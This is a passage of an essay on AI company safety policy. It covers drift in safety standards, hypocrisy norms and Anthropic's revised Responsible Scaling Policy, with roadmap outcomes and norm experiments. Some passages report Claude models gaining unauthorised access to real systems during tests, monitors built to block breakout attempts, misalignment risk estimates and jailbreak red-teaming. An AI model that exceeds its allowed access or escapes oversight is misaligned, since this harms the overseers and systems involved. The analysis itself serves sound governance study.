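The accident histories are evidence because investigators examined all three disasters in great detail. A review of 33 studies also found signs of the same drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But Barkett and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift leads to disaster.

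The paper's claim about AI companies rests mainly on analogy. It cites researchers who resigned over safety and companies' repeated revisions of their own policies, but concedes that both would also fit organisations that were learning and adapting. It also cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which is good evidence that OpenAI's containment failed but doesn't establish that OpenAI had slowly come to tolerate weak containment. AI companies are also much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, although the paper argues that awareness isn't enough to prevent drift.

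Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell drift from learning. If companies are learning, their policy revisions should follow new safety information, and their danger thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If they are drifting, the revisions should follow competitive events, and the wording should become more permissive. The frameworks that several companies have weakened are an obvious place to start applying this test, but the paper leaves that for future research.

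The paper also complicates the case for simply keeping the standard high. It argues that normalization happens more through following rules than breaking them, so a company could complete every required safety process and still drift. If the company interprets the standard and grades itself, it can loosen its interpretation without changing the wording. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend outside evaluators who don't depend on the companies for access or money, and safety teams that managers with a launch deadline can't overrule. A high standard is probably much better at limiting drift when someone other than the company judges compliance.

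### Ideals as a lever

Some researchers who study organisations think ideals can be useful even when a company is nowhere near meeting them. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that gaps between a company's words and its conduct can stimulate improvement. CSR, or corporate social responsibility, is what a company does about its effects on society and the environment.

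*Timely Hypocrisy* (2020) explains that a company's stated ideal gives critics "ammunition" to demand better practices. The company can no longer say the issue is none of its business, and has to explain why it has fallen short. Even an excuse for a delay can help, because in making it the company concedes that the goal is right, and critics can then ask for a new date. Competitors may also copy the ideal, until the whole industry expects companies to pursue it.

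Their examples come from other researchers' case studies. Shell's lofty language about sustainable development forced it into discussions with its critics, and it eventually changed some of its practices. At the drug company Novo Nordisk, corporate social responsibility (CSR) managers acted as "internal activists" and changed how other managers understood the subject. Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*, an article promoting Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, quotes an executive who calls public statements a "commitment device". Her interviewees have an interest in believing such statements matter, so their word isn't strong evidence.

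An AI safety researcher who wants to delay a launch could point to a threshold the company has published, rather than having only her own opinion to set against the sales team's. A journalist could also ask the company about the threshold afterwards. If the company lowers it to match its latest model, neither of them can use it to challenge the launch.

Christensen and his co-authors say that talk isn't enough, and that the people who hear an ideal have to take it seriously and demand action, while tolerating some inconsistency in the meantime. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms all supported ending child slavery, yet cheap cocoa from West Africa still depended on child labour. The organisational theorist Nils Brunsson is more pessimistic and thinks talk often substitutes for action. A firm might set up a council on gender equality, for example, which reassures everyone that somebody is dealing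 with the problem and lets the firm put off doing anything about it.

In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), Christensen and colleagues emphasize that a company can't control what happens after it announces an ideal, because that depends on how a range of people respond. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) warns that aspirational talk may at first attract employees' attention and scrutiny, but that employees disengage if managers keep repeating claims that contradict what the company does. An AI company that did this could lose the support of the people most likely to hold it to its word.

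It is hard to say how often ideals lead to improvement. A case study of one company, Shell, can't rule out that critics would have forced it to change without any sustainability slogans. Stating an ideal also gives critics grounds to attack a company, which causes overexposure. Christensen and colleagues see the same danger, and want critics to negotiate reasonable deadlines with companies while keeping up the pressure.

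### Why false claims need a price

The most serious challenge to tolerating hypocrisy is a model in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025), by Alexander Schaefer and Matthew Jeffers. They find it odd that conservatives criticise the environmentalist Al Gore for his large home and his flights, which conservatives don't normally object to in others. Even when people approve of what a hypocrite says, his words don't make up for what he does, and often make it seem worse. Schaefer and Jeffers think judging hypocrites this way helps people work out whom to trust.

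In one thought experiment, a vegan organisation wants to hire a committed vegan. Some applicants are vegans, but others eat meat and just want a comfortable job. Every applicant gains 1 from being hired and 0 from being turned down. The employer gains 1 from hiring a vegan, 0 from hiring a meat-eater, and *a*, which is between 0 and 1, from hiring nobody.

If applicants lose nothing by lying, they all claim to be vegan and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Hiring one of them is worth *p* on average, where *p* is the share of applicants who are vegan, so the employer hires only if *p* is greater than *a*. If half the applicants are vegan and *a* is 0.6, the employer hires nobody. The real vegans then lose the job because the employer can't tell them from the liars.

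Now suppose that a liar faces a penalty *c*. A meat-eater who gets the job by lying ends up with 1 − *c*, compared with 0 for telling the truth. If *c* is greater than 1, lying leaves meat-eaters worse off, so they admit what they are and the employer can safely hire the vegans. Public anger at hypocrites can serve as this penalty. But liars often get away with it, so the penalty has to be larger when they are less likely to be caught. If people catch one liar in five, the penalty must be more than five times the value of the job.

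AI companies could gain a reputation for being careful, which attracts customers and employees. If the public doesn't object when companies break safety promises, careless companies will make such promises too, and careful companies will find it harder to prove they are different. Schaefer warns in Gambini's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) that too little moral outrage leads to a breakdown in moral communication.

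This conflicts with the idea of ideals as a lever. Christensen and his co-authors want some tolerance for companies that haven't yet lived up to their words, and they note that companies tend to state aspirations as if describing what they already do. In the signalling model, those statements are false claims that people should penalise. A company could avoid the conflict by saying that it has not reached the goal, but it would then get less of the immediate credit that made the bolder wording attractive.

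Schaefer and Jeffers see much less reason to penalize someone who admits to falling short, as Critch's reformative hypocrite does, because the admission cancels the false signal. They cite experiments in which people judged such "honest hypocrites" no worse than those who broke the same rule without ever endorsing it. Demanding standards are therefore compatible with a strict norm against hypocrisy, provided that companies admit when they fall short.

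The model is still a theory about why people dislike hypocrisy, and the researchers who proposed it say that experiments have yet to compare it with rival theories. They also oppose unlimited outrage, because blaming people has its own downsides and partisans misuse accusations of hypocrisy to discredit opponents. The Tonearm's *Michael Hallsworth* introduces *The Hypocrisy Trap*, a book that makes the stronger claim that relentless attacks on hypocrisy produce more of it. Schaefer and Jeffers would give extra praise to people who expose hypocrisy on their own side, since they have something to lose by doing so.

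### Telling reform from a pose

A lab that only pretends to want regulation can make the same speeches as one that means it. Critch acknowledges that this pretense can pass for reformative hypocrisy for long periods. The pretense may also be profitable. Barkett and colleagues observe that some of the companies creating AI risks also warn about them most prominently, and that talking about safety has become part of their commercial identity.

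Under the signalling model, outsiders should look for acts that are harder for a pretender than for a sincere reformer. Calling for "regulation" when no legislature is considering a bill carries almost no risk. Supporting a specific bill is more informative, because a company that secretly wants no rules might end up bound by it. Even this support can mislead, since a large company may like a rule because it would burden smaller competitors, or publicly support a bill it expects to fail.

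Admissions are also easier to trust when they are specific. A company that names the rule it broke before critics find out exposes itself to criticism that an insincere company would rather avoid, while a general statement that it isn't perfect exposes it to very little. Critch suggests rewarding honesty that comes with action in support of broader reform, which at least means outsiders don't have to guess what executives privately believe.

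Covert lobbying is the hardest case because outsiders may not learn of it until years later, after the company has received the credit. A company's conduct after a rule takes effect is easier to observe but may still be ambiguous. Anthropic's separate document for SB 53 could be an attempt to put its real promises beyond the law's reach, or it could be what a cautious lawyer would recommend to a company that intended to keep them anyway.

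## The case for separating what is needed from what is promised

A safety framework usually both describes the protection a dangerous model would need and commits the company to providing it. When a model would need more protection than the company will provide, the company has to either understate the danger or make a promise it won't keep. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to avoid this problem by listing what is needed and what it promises in separate columns.

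Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he gives an insider's account of how the old version affected the people working under it, including what happened to their effort when a standard was within reach and when it wasn't.

### The old policy and its way out

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined rising levels of dangerous capability and matched each with a set of protections, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release. Williams and Freund recall that the company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

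Anthropic's policy had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the clause much broader. If another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic could lower its own, and it said it would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought Anthropic would pause regardless of what its rivals did.

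METR had suggested this kind of exit when it first proposed such policies. A company using it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

### Two columns instead of one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, contains a table that sets the company's own plans beside what it thinks the whole industry would have to do. In shortened form, three of its four rows look like this:

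| What a model can do | What every leading developer should do | What Anthropic plans to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Help expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with security that can resist state-level thieves | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |
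| Do, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Make the case even for users backed by leading states, and for malicious insiders up to the chief executive | Pursue goals for security research, monitoring and testing, and publish the results |

In the first row the columns nearly match, and Anthropic expects to meet both. By the last row they differ widely. Anthropic explains the gap as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

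Anthropic kept part of its pause commitment. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it hasn't matched them. Both conditions are narrow, and Anthropic decides whether they hold. It says it will make a significant effort to copy a rival's better protection if doing so is no more burdensome than it was for the rival, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), an April update added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which was already the case.

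Two new documents are meant to make up for what Anthropic dropped. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that should be "ambitious, yet achievable". Anthropic says they aren't hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a model in the last row of the table and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request a review and approve the reviewers.

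### A target within reach

Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He therefore has a personal stake in both the company and the decision, although some of what he reports makes neither look good.

He says the original aim was to create a "forcing function". Once a company has said a particular model isn't safe without certain protections, it would be embarrassed to fall short, so it works hard to put them in place. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

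ASL-3 came closest to working this way. Among other things, it required Anthropic to make its models resistant to jailbreaks, or ways of tricking a model out of its safeguards, that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Largely because of pressure from the policy, researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. But much of the difficulty was organisational. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap to run. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who could have exemptions. Partner companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

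Many of the people involved were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because the goal was public and leadership backed it, and that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks otherwise. Anthropic also published a report on how it met the standard. When staff later proposed weakening something, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

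At Anthropic, the standard seems to have helped mainly because several departments could see the same target and knew that everyone else could see it too. Alexander's argument doesn't really describe this, because it assumes each person decides separately whether respectability is worth the effort. This is a second reason to set targets people think they can meet, since people won't reorganise their work around a goal their colleagues have given up on.

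Karnofsky isn't sure the result justified the energy. A commenter on his post is more doubtful, estimating that about ten hours of work will jailbreak basically any model, which would hardly delay anyone serious about building a biological weapon. The commenter admits to having thought about the question for only about five hours. If the estimate is right, ASL-3 is decent evidence that an achievable standard can concentrate effort, but much weaker evidence that the effort made people safer.

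The policy's effect on security was mixed. It directed attention to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it. Anthropic put particular effort into limiting how fast data could leave its network. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected a lot of duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

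Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some believed Anthropic had to protect the weights even from technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read the standard in a way that Anthropic could probably have met without the new limits. Although ASL-3 was within reach, the company lowered it slightly in May 2025 by amending a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 the same month.

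### A target out of reach

People at Anthropic generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

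The urgency ASL-3 had produced was gone. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement never applied. This is close to what Alexander predicts for the salesman whose target is a billion vacuum cleaners, except that Anthropic's staff kept making ordinary improvements.

Karnofsky also describes a problem that Alexander doesn't consider. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to stop or slow down alone, at great cost and, in his view, for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the protections were on track, though he doesn't think the company made an unreasonable decision.

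The public record partly supports him. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, in its new policy, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI would double the pace of AI progress. It also stopped promising the formal safety argument that crossing the lower threshold would have required, although it had begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and these covered some of the same material.

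This timing fits Karnofsky's account of pressure on the company's judgment, but it fits equally well with the less flattering explanation that Anthropic changed the threshold because its models were about to reach it.

The two standards differed in clarity as well as in how much they demanded. ASL-3 spelled out what people had to build, whereas Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4. A vague target may fail to motivate people even if they could reach it. The pressure on risk assessment seems to have come from combining a very large penalty with self-grading. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty, but having someone outside the company do the assessment should also have relieved the pressure, without changing the standard. One company's experience with two standards can't show which of these differences mattered most.

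He concludes that the best targets are ambitious, achievable and likely to be worth hitting even if circumstances change. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. He accepts that embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews are a weaker threat than having to stop training models, but he doubts that the threat of having to stop ever did much to motivate companies.

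### Why not wait for the emergency?

Anthropic could instead have kept the old policy and invoked its escape clause if needed. The company would then have had to say publicly that AI had become dangerous and that the company was going ahead anyway, which might have alarmed governments into acting.

Karnofsky expects that nobody would have been alarmed. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince anyone that they are dangerous, and he thinks it may last a long time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work in this zone would seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors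 would treat its absence as an opportunity. If it invoked the clause and carried on, other developers would learn that they could drop a safety commitment once it became inconvenient and that nobody would mind.

Critics would say the rewrite taught the same lesson. Karnofsky replies that revising a policy with reasons sends a better message than escaping it at the last minute, and that the old policy was distorting people's work every day it stayed in force. He doesn't rule out Anthropic pausing alone, and has a private document on when that might be right, but he doesn't believe he could specify the circumstances reliably enough to promise a pause.

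Part of Karnofsky's case rests on feasibility. The security level that Anthropic moved into its industry-wide recommendations is mostly the fourth of five defined by the research organisation RAND, and he argues that a company couldn't reach it soon while staying in the race. He doesn't claim that it is impossible, and RAND's phrase "currently not possible" refers to the fifth and highest level. His argument is therefore about what Anthropic should be willing to give up, and someone who puts less value on keeping Anthropic at the frontier could accept all his facts and still want the old promise back.

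### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The commenter who doubted the jailbreak figures has a more serious complaint. The commenter says Anthropic employees insisted more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and invited people to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. As an example, the commenter quotes an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company. Hubinger disputes that reading of the exchange and says he was answering a different complaint, that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause.

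Employees also said that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't. The commenter, an amateur in computer security, thought this absurd and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it came due. Many employees dismissed the prediction and advised deferring to the company's security chief. The prediction was right, and making it required no inside knowledge, only noticing that the standard was far too expensive for a company that wanted to keep up with its rivals.

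Other readers said that people had chosen jobs because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that he is surprised how few specifics anyone has given about who promised what to whom. In the post, though, he accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The written policy mostly supports Anthropic because it always allowed for revisions, but what employees reportedly said in conversation mostly supports the critics.

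In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the change as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about which models Anthropic will release. The company promises to make a good argument for safety and decides for itself whether the argument is good.

The more general objection behind this is that a promise doesn't bind anyone if whoever made it can rewrite it at will. Karnofsky says "at will" is wrong, since it took him about a year of hard work to get the change through. He wants revisions to be somewhat difficult, but less difficult than this one was. He would also like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse.

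A year's delay is a real constraint, and many corporate policies have much weaker protection. But it didn't stop Anthropic from loosening the one clause that would have burdened it most. Much of a promise's value comes from the presumption against loosening it. If outsiders are willing to reconsider the merits every time, a company needs only a decent argument for going back on its word, and clever people can usually find one. Karnofsky's points about changing circumstances seem to me a better reason to make fewer promises than to relax ones that people already rely on.

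None of this counts against separating needs from promises at the outset. If Anthropic had published separate lists of needs and promises in 2023, it would have had much less to take back. But its staff might have done less work on ASL-3, if they were driven by the belief that they were bound. Karnofsky thinks shared knowledge of the goal mattered more. If he is right, Anthropic lost a good deal of trust for little benefit by appearing to make a binding promise.

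### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep the pause commitment, honour it and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to the risk from everyone else's models. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

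They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pause commitment would have caused an outcry, but there probably won't be one over a Risk Report that concludes the release is justified even though the danger is too high. They also think Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They say that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

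Their main worry about the industry is that other companies will copy the weakening and leave out the rest. Many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and several have weakened them too, though it is hard to tell whether they were following Anthropic. Karnofsky hopes that they will instead feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports and roadmaps. Companies have copied improvements before. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. But Anthropic had more to offer as a model then, because its framework was new and promised a pause.

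Barkett and colleagues proposed distinguishing drift from learning by what prompts a revision and whether the wording gets looser or stricter. The February rewrite looks at least partly like drift by that test, because Anthropic justified it by what competitors might do and loosened its promises about more advanced models. Karnofsky would object that he was correcting design flaws. The April changes are easier to call learning. They gave the trust more power over outside reviews and made the threshold for automated research more precise. However, that threshold had two possible readings, and Anthropic chose the one its models will probably reach later.

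### What became of the goals

The new design has been running long enough for a first check. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording. By late November 2026 the main goals stood as follows:

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
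| Write an internal report on retaining customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| List and cost the parts of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
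| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due, and now wider in scope |

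The jailbreak goal is the best example in favor of the approach. In February, Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching it because it was a research problem. The company built an automated system and compared it with people who had competed for rewards to break Anthropic's biological weapons filters. The system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other, and it took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the human contest. Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result, so an independent repeat would be useful.

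Some of the other successes are weak evidence about motivation, because Anthropic was "highly confident" from the start that it could write the data report and begin some security projects.

The postponement came ten days before the deadline. Anthropic said it had moved people to its broader security goal, where they would do more good. The goal had also included simulating physical security controls, and in October the company said it hadn't focused on those, "in favor of other work". In its policy, Anthropic says it will try to avoid lowering a goal merely because it can't deliver. Outsiders have to take its word that these were changes of priority rather than failures to deliver.

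The clearest shortfall is the retired goal, which concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. The company kept the public version up to date and tested its models against it, but challenged its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data, because the check had found nothing that other reviews had missed. Then, 18 days after the deadline, it removed the goal while it considered which alignment goals work best. That may well be sensible, but a company that is free to retire a goal never has to record it as a failure. To its credit, Anthropic published the original wording next to the outcome, so anyone can compare them.

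Anthropic has mostly kept these smaller promises, and there are signs that it is also moving towards meeting the larger need. In May, its staff doubted that running systems on isolated networks would be feasible in the next year or two, but by October the company planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. However, the roadmap gives no overall measure of how close Anthropic is to being able to stop a state-backed thief, so outsiders can't judge its progress.

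### What the company disclosed, and what made it act

Karnofsky predicted that Risk Reports would be more honest if bad news no longer triggered a pause. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, is reasonable evidence that he was right. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights several admissions in the 186-page document. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and revised its earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. It had also become less sure about automated research, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

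Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports. He found a lot of new information that Anthropic didn't have to reveal, some of it alarming, though he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones it disclosed.

Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk is weaker evidence of candour than its reporting of the classifier gap. Anthropic attributes the higher estimate to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, which were already public, whereas nobody outside the company seems to have known about the gap. The gap also makes ASL-3 somewhat less impressive, since classifiers against chemical and biological misuse were the part of that standard Karnofsky was proudest of.

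The admissions didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its strongest at the time. Anthropic didn't plan to release it, but wasn't slowing development broadly. Williams and Freund had expected a frank report to draw less of a reaction than a broken promise.

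Anthropic did make large security changes that summer, and incidents prompted most of them. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because an outside evaluator's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists the changes that followed. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also gave outside testers safety practices to follow.

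Other changes in that post date from early April, well before the incidents became public. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Around the same time, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic attributes the security drive to the arrival of Mythos, which well-resourced attackers might want to steal, and to the rapid growth in its own use of AI agents. It doesn't mention the roadmap. The security drive and the roadmap probably overlapped, because in May the roadmap log recorded a shift of resources towards the company-wide security goal. But that goal had been public for only weeks, and a more dangerous model seems a more likely cause of the urgency.

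It is also unclear whether meeting every roadmap goal would have prevented the incidents. The monitoring goal concerns development inside Anthropic, but these failures happened in someone else's test environment. The company says its hardening work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The alignment goal relied heavily on audits of new models, and Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. An achievable goal can get people to finish the work it sets, but it doesn't ensure that they chose the right work.

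Within two months of dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic had halted much of its product work for security reasons, and in the summer it halted some training. Its policy required neither. These stoppages suggest that a frightening model or a bad incident can influence the company at least as much as its published goals. They don't show that Anthropic would stop at a real danger threshold, because both were much smaller than the pause it had once promised and the second came after a public embarrassment.

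The industry-wide column is harder to check, because Anthropic can advance it only by persuading others. In October, Anthropic added two policy goals to the roadmap. One is a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, an arrangement Anthropic had promised in September to adopt itself. The other, due by 15 January 2027, is a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development. It bears directly on the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. Anthropic can also meet this second goal by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

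## Whether demanding standards put people off: the experiments

We can't tell from Anthropic's experience with ASL-4 whether the standard's difficulty, its vagueness or the threat of a pause mattered most. Experiments can separate these factors by changing one at a time. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments on most parts of the claim that demanding standards put people off, though nearly always with individuals and often for small sums of money.

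The experiments bear on four questions: whether people comply less when they hear that most others don't, whether people give less when asked for more, whether hard goals make people give up, and whether someone who preaches a standard and breaks it is judged more harshly than someone who never preached it.

### Hearing that others fail

Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park used to carry off more than a ton of fossilised wood a month, mostly in small pieces. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested four signs there on consecutive weekends. They put a sign at the start of a path, laid 20 marked pieces of wood along the path, and came back two hours later to count what was left. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

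| Message on the sign | Pieces laid out | Pieces taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 300 | 5 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 300 | 16 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 300 | 15 | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 240 | 19 | 7.92% |

The theft rate under the last sign was nearly five times the rate under the first. But the signs differ in more than one way, since the first is worded as a request and the last as a description of what other people did. The third and fourth signs are a fairer comparison because both describe other visitors. If those two signs worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the one between them would still turn up by chance about one time in six. Cialdini and colleagues report no results for a path without a sign, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning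 the thefts was worse than having no sign.

The percentages are shares of the pieces of wood, not of the visitors. Schwitzgebel confuses the two when he suggests that 92% of visitors may have been following an absolute rule against stealing. The study included 2,655 visitors, and 55 pieces went missing, so at most about one visitor in fifty took anything.

Cialdini and colleagues conclude that deploring how common a bad behaviour is also informs people that it is common. They advise campaigners to present the behaviour as rare and widely disapproved of. That would have been true in the park, where very few visitors steal. A critic of AI companies can't honestly describe missing a standard as rare when most companies miss it. The critic could still pick a standard that most companies meet, such as publishing a framework, and name the ones that don't.

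An experiment on household energy use suggests that people are most likely to slack off when they learn they are doing better than others. When researchers told people how much energy their neighbours used, heavy users cut back, but light users started using more. The increase disappeared when the researchers added a message of approval for light users and disapproval for heavy ones. By analogy, a headline saying that most companies fail would weaken motivation among the companies doing better than most, and some praise for them might prevent this.

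Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, separated the influence of what others do from that of what others think is right. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of some money to share with a stranger who has no say. They led players to expect either selfishness or fairness from others. When players' beliefs about what others did conflicted with their beliefs about what others approved of, only the beliefs about behaviour significantly affected their choices. Schwitzgebel puts selfish choices at roughly 50% in one condition and 70% in another.

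That result looks bad for injunctive norms that nobody follows, such as a pause commitment that every signatory expects the others to drop. But it doesn't always recur. *The importance of peers for compliance with norms of fair sharing* (Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo, 2017) reports experiments with 850 people, built around a game with two givers and one recipient. In one version, each giver had £12 and could hand over up to £4, and the second giver saw how much the first gave. When the first gave little, people rated it more acceptable for the second to give little too. Yet on average the second giver's gift didn't depend on the first's. Some second givers copied the first, some did the opposite and some ignored the information.

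Two opposing effects may cancel out in the average. A stingy first giver sets a bad example but also leaves the recipient poorer, which gives the second giver a reason to be generous. When chance decided how much the recipient already had, players gave more to poorer recipients. A company might likewise do more about safety because its rivals are careless, though it can't make up for their carelessness as easily as a giver can top up a gift.

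The largest experiments in this area test whether people follow rules when nothing forces them to. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) recruited 14,034 people for a series of online tasks. In the basic task, participants moved a circle across the screen while their earnings shrank, and the rule was to wait at a red light. Nobody was watching, and breaking the rule hurt no one. Between 55% and 70% of participants waited, even though waiting cost them about half their possible earnings. Rule-breaking increased moderately when participants could see others break the rule.

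Good examples seem to have less influence than bad ones. In the experiment in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, people who saw others break a rule broke it much more often themselves, while seeing others obey made little difference. The effect was stronger when people felt close to those they observed, and small violations sometimes led to larger ones. If companies behave similarly, one company that meets a demanding standard won't do much to get others to meet it. This counts against the hope that a few exemplary companies will eventually make falling short shameful.

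Hearing that others fail to meet a standard probably does lower compliance, by an amount that varies a great deal between settings. But these experiments concern standards that other people break for any reason, including undemanding ones such as leaving a stone on the ground. The findings would apply equally to an easy safety rule that companies neglected.

### Asking for more

Grodeck and Schoenegger (2022), in *Demanding the Morally Demanding*, varied how strongly they asked people to give to charity. They recruited 2,500 people online, gave each a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to GiveDirectly, a charity that helps people in poor countries. A control group read about British parliamentary procedure. Everyone else read a two-paragraph moral argument about global poverty. For some, the argument ended with an extra sentence saying that they could do a lot of good by giving,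 should give, or were morally obligated to give.

The argument raised the share of people who donated by 11 percentage points and the total donated by 52%. The extra sentences about obligation had no detectable effect on how many people gave. Grodeck and Schoenegger then repeated the main comparison with 1,200 people, who read the text on the website of Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge part of their income. This time the argument raised the share of donors by 12 points and the total by 43%, and the language of obligation again had no detectable effect. In the first experiment, donors who had read that they were obligated gave slightly less than other donors, but this didn't happen in the second.

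The samples were fairly large, so the null result is decent evidence against a big backlash. If telling people that they were obligated changed the share who gave, the change was probably less than 10% in either direction in the first experiment and less than 7.5% in the second.

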